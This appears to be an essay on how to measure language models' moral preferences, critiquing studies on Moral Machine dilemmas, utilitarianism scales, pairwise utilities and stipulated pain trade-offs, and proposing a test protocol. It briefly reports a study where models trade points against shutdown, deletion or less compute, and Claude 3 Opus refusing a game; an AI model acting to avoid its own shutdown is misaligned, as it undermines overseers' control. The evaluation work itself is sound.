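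Oh and Demberg reran the study and found that, in the generated scenarios that contrasted a larger group with a smaller one, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always picks the same case would therefore appear to value saving more lives or fewer, depending on which case it picks. This happened with Llama 2 7B, whose apparent values almost entirely reversed when the labels became "(A)" and "(B)", because it then chose "(B)" in nearly all of its valid answers.

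A regression with a term for the label could correct the estimate for group size, since each label sometimes goes with the larger group. It could not correct the estimate for inaction, because the same label meant action in all 24,805 original scenarios that contrasted swerving with staying on course. A preference for a label and a preference for inaction then predict the same answers, and no analysis of those data can separate them, so Oh and Demberg had to generate new, balanced scenarios.

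Some models still had extreme biases on the balanced scenarios. One version of OLMo answered "Case 2" 96% of the time, and most of its apparent values were close to zero. But in scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, it chose "Case 1" 296 times when that spared the passengers and twice when it spared the pedestrians, out of about 12,500 scenarios of each kind. In signal detection terms, the hit rate is 2.4% and the false-alarm rate 0.016%. That gives a criterion of 2.8, which is a very strong bias against "Case 1", but also a d′ of 1.6, so the model did distinguish passengers from pedestrians, which the overall rate hides. The exact d′ is uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on only two answers.

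Oh and Demberg's case against earlier conclusions is strongest for small models. Llama 3.1 70B used the two labels about equally often on the balanced data and had fairly consistent preferences on several attributes, although 20% of its answers changed when letters replaced the case labels. The models also answered accurately when a scenario contained no dilemma, which suggests that they could read the stories. Such questions can serve as catch trials.

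The balanced data would support a better analysis than the usual averages. The Moral Machine already varies how many more people one outcome spares, so an evaluator could fit a curve relating the model's choices to that difference, with separate terms for the label and for swerving. Unclear replies need their own category. In the replication with Llama 2, about 20% of replies chose neither case, and the analysis left them out. In many of them, the model objected to choosing at all, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response in principle.

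### Agreement scales

Questionnaires ask for a rating instead of a choice. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks for agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that we should help everyone equally even at a cost to ourselves. Four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Most models agreed with the beneficence statements more than a human sample did and rejected the harm statements more firmly.

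Each statement came with six different instructions, some of which reversed the scale so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". Averaging over them is a sensible precaution, since Jung and colleagues found that reversing the answer options on a sexism questionnaire left as few as 19% of one model's answers unchanged. But averaging also makes a fixed response habit look like an opinion. A model that always answers "7" scores 7 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, and its average of 4 looks like neutrality.

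The spread of the scores would reveal such a model, because their standard deviation would be 3, the largest possible with an average of 4. Falcon 40B had a standard deviation of 2.76 on beneficence, so a fixed habit is a plausible explanation. Marraffini and colleagues discarded this score and four others for their high variance, using a cut-off they chose by eye. Splitting the variance into parts due to the instructions, the statements and random sampling would be better than discarding the scores, and would need no new data.

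Reversing the scale does not remove a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. In both statements the paper quotes in full, agreeing is the utilitarian answer. If every statement works this way, a tendency to agree raises both the beneficence and harm scores, and subtracting one from the other removes it, at least if it raises both equally. The difference between the two scores is 0.34 points in the human sample. It is larger in ten of the 11 models with both scores, reaching 4.17 in Gemini Pro 1.0, and smaller only in Claude 3 Opus, at 0.16. So a uniform tendency to agree cannot explain the main finding, but it could explain how strongly a model seems to endorse beneficence. To measure that endorsement, an evaluator needs statements that a utilitarian would reject.

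The harm statements also don't specify how many people are saved, using phrases such as "if more people are saved overall". A low score could mean that a model would rate such harm low for any number saved, or that it interpreted the phrase as a small number. Replacing the phrase with a stated number n, and varying n, would produce a curve instead of a single rating.

### Utilities from pairwise choices

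*Utility Engineering* comes closer to psychophysics because it varies quantities directly. A model repeatedly chooses between two outcomes, such as saving 10 people from one country or 100 from another. The fit treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The method presents every pair in both orders and averages the results. On close pairs, some models chose "A" in both orders, or "B" in both. The paper interprets this as a strategy for expressing indifference when a model has to choose, and supports this by showing that utilities fitted to averaged answers predict other choices better.

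A fixed preference for a letter would produce the same pattern. For example, a preference for "A" could add 2 to the log-odds of choosing it, whatever the options are.

| True preference for x, in log-odds | Chooses x when x is "A" | Chooses x when x is "B" | Average | Without the letter bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 15% | 53% | 57% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |

In the first row, the model almost always chooses "A" and seems indifferent, although it slightly prefers x. In the second row, its preference is strong enough to show despite the bias. As with averaged "approve" and "oppose" answers, the model looks less sensitive than it is. Adding a term for the order to the fit would avoid this without new data.

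The fit has no lapse term either, and the way unreadable answers are counted can have nearly the same effect as lapses. In its replication with seven models, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counted each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. If 10% of the answers to a pair are unreadable, the measured rate cannot exceed 95%, however strong the preference. Recording these answers separately would avoid the problem.

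In that replication, utility almost always rose with the number saved within each nationality, religion or species, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This is good evidence that the models could read the numbers, but weak evidence about how much weight the models gave them, because saving more people from the same country involves no trade-off, as with the expiring medicine.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticised the exchange rates between nationalities more directly. It asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the countries that *Utility Engineering* had used. The model favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose the neutral midpoint for every pair of countries on a five-point scale.

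This shows that the ranking depends on forcing a choice, but it doesn't show that the model values all the lives equally. GPT-4o may have learned to answer "no preference" to any question that compares nationalities, or its preferences may be too slight to make it choose a side. Keeping the neutral option and varying the number of lives would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answers "no preference" when the choice is between saving ten people from one country and 10,000 from another, it is probably responding to the topic regardless of the numbers. If it chooses the 10,000, an evaluator can reduce the ratio until the neutral answer returns, which limits how differently the model could value lives from the two countries.

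Even well-measured utilities may have little influence on what a model does outside the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* told models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judge models, which did not see the outcome, preferred texts written for a high-utility outcome over those written for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the prompt urged the model to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could write better. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons of high and low utilities were ties, which the percentages exclude, and a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The result is still a good reason not to treat a fitted utility as a goal that the model pursues in other tasks.

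### Trade-offs with stipulated pain and pleasure

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of fitting choice curves to a graded quantity of this sort. Nine models played a text game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one condition, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity. In another, choosing 2 brought pleasure. The intensity was given either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pleasure, "exhilarating"), with 50 answers at each level. Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and calculated the intensity at which a model would give up the points half the time.

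Several models had clear curves. With numerical pain levels, the log-odds of choosing 3 fell by 2.79 per level in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1.61 in GPT-4o. When the game included no pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time, which shows that they understood it.

Keeling and colleagues counted refusals as giving up the points, which can by itself create a slope. On the verbal pleasure scale, Claude 3 Opus had a significant slope of −0.82, which they describe as graded sensitivity to pleasure. At the four highest levels, it refused to play in 154 of 200 runs, and some of its replies mentioned addiction. Much of this apparent sensitivity is therefore a refusal rate that changes with the wording. Keeling and colleagues publish the refusals, so others could fit separate curves to refusals and choices.

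A logistic curve also handles extreme answers badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched so cleanly on the verbal pain scale that its slope had no finite estimate. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have masked a graded response in such models. Alternatively, the models may have avoided pain every time because choosing 2 instead of 3 gave up only one point. Raising the stakes to 100 or 10,000 points would test this. Varying points and pain together would also provide the second quantity needed to separate weight from noise.

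Pain was always assigned to option 3, so moving it to another number would be a useful format check. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a later paper that traces such decisions inside a model, uses nearly the same prompts.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, and replaced pleasure with free time. It also added an intensity of zero, which works as a catch trial because a model that still gives up points at zero is reacting to the word "shutdown" rather than to any risk of it. Of 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 had a significant slope, but only five met the paper's standard for coherent preferences.

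That standard mixes the slope with the crossing point. One of its measures compares choices at intensities 0–5 with those at higher intensities. If a model switches completely between 5 and 6, its choices differ by 100 percentage points between the two groups. If it switches just as sharply between 0 and 1, they differ by only 17, because five of the six lower levels already lie beyond its threshold. Reporting the slope and the crossing point separately would avoid penalising models for a low threshold.

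### A minimum protocol for the medicine example

No published study appears to have fitted a curve with lapse terms to a language model's responses as a moral quantity varies. The design below would produce suitable data for the medicine example, using 40 stories in which a scarce resource is due to go to 100 patients but could go to n others instead.

- Levels: n is 13, 45, 140, 450, 1,300 or 13,000. These values surround the point at which a model that counts all lives equally would be evenly split.
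- Extreme values: n is also 2 or 90 million, to measure the asymptotes. The story has to make the largest number believable, for example by making the batch the seed stock for a factory.
- Mirrored frames: half of the questions ask about diverting the batch and half about stopping a diversion.
- Crossed formats: in each frame, acting means "yes" in half of the questions and "no" in the other half, and the instruction prints each word first equally often. With the two frames, this makes eight versions of every question.
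- Non-moral control: ten stories ask whether a lorry due to deliver 100 boxes to one shop should deliver n boxes to another. They use the same levels and the same eight versions.
- Catch trials: either the 100 patients or the n others no longer need the medicine.
- Reply categories: act, do not act, undecided, refusal and unreadable.

The levels avoid round numbers because models may respond to them differently. In *Cash or Comfort?*, some models rejected payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 although they accepted slightly smaller ones. If models treat round numbers of lives in a similar way, this quirk would affect every level of a test at 10, 100 and 1,000.

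| Part | Stories | Conditions per story | Versions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | 40 | 8 values of n | 8 | 2,560 |
| Non-moral control | 10 | 8 values of n | 8 | 640 |
| Catch trials | 40 | 2 kinds | 8 | 640 |
| Repeats of dilemma questions | | | | 256 |
| Total | | | | 4,096 |

Apart from the 256 repeats, the evaluator should ask each question only once, because new stories add more information than repeats. The repeats go at the end, to check whether the model has drifted. The evaluator should send the other questions in random order and start a fresh conversation for every question. The evaluator should then fit the combined formula with separate terms for each story and one term for the printed order.

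Forty stories give moderate precision. If crossing points vary between stories with a standard deviation of 1.7 tenfold steps, the 95% interval for their average spans a factor of about 3.5 in each direction. If the leaning towards inaction varies with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, its average will be accurate to about ±0.3. That would be enough to detect most of the leanings implied by the results in *OMIT the Action*, but not to rank models that differ slightly.

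The next table gives the likeliest cause of each pattern and a check to make before accepting it. Several patterns can occur together.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion curve rises, stopping curve falls, and both cross 50% at about the same n | The model weighs the number and has little leaning | Compare the slope with the one for boxes |
| Diversion crosses at a much larger n than stopping | Leaning towards inaction | If boxes show the same gap, it has little to do with harm. Offer "undecided" to see whether the model simply has no preference between the two points |
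| The choice changes when "yes" and "no" swap meanings | Preference for a word or for affirming the question | Use letters as answers |
| The choice changes with the printed order | Position bias | Look for it in close cases, where it should be largest |
| At every n, the model rarely diverts and usually stops a diversion | A rule that protects the 100 patients, or no weight on numbers | Use the same-patients, two-clinics and killing scenarios |
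| Flat for lives and for boxes | The model does not use the number in this format | Show several values of n together |
| Flat up to 13,000, different at 90 million | The crossing point lies between them | Add levels in the gap |
| The curve levels off early and catch trials fail equally often | Lapses | Read the failed replies for parsing errors |
| The curve levels off early but catch trials succeed | A fixed answer in some stories | Plot each story separately |
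| Gradual overall, abrupt within each story | Thresholds differ between stories | Report the slope within stories |
| Refusals increase with n | A reaction to the scale of the deaths | Ask a factual question about the same story |

### What it costs, and when a simpler test is enough

Generating the answers would cost only about $80 per model. This assumes that a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each of 4,096 answers, or about 8 million tokens in total, at $10 per million tokens.

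Writing the questions takes more work. Each medical story needs four texts for the dilemma (two frames, each with two meanings of "yes") and eight for the catch trials, and each control story needs four. Software can fill in n and the printed order, but that still leaves 520 texts. Checking them takes about 43 hours at five minutes each. This checking is needed because a mirrored version that changes who has a claim to the medicine would produce a false leaning. Evaluators could share the texts, though a published set may end up in the training data of later models.

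This effort isn't worthwhile for many purposes. A company that wants to know how its chatbot answers one fixed question should ask that question, because users will get the answer with its biases included. A developer who wants to know whether an update changed anything can send the same prompts to both versions, and needs the full design only to explain a difference.

A short screening test can also show whether the full test is worth running. Asking about 40 stories at a single value of n, in both frames and with both meanings of "yes", takes 160 answers. Each of the four rates has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a bias like Claude Sonnet 4.5's toward "no". Himmelreich needed only 100 answers per wording to show that GPT-4o's trolley result depended on the prompt.

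A more precise curve may not help predict what a model will do when it writes letters or gives advice. The questionnaire scores that Jung and colleagues collected did not predict such behaviour, and measuring them more precisely would not necessarily have changed that. An evaluator who wants to predict this behaviour on a fixed budget should spend most of it on realistic tasks, and vary the number of people affected within them.
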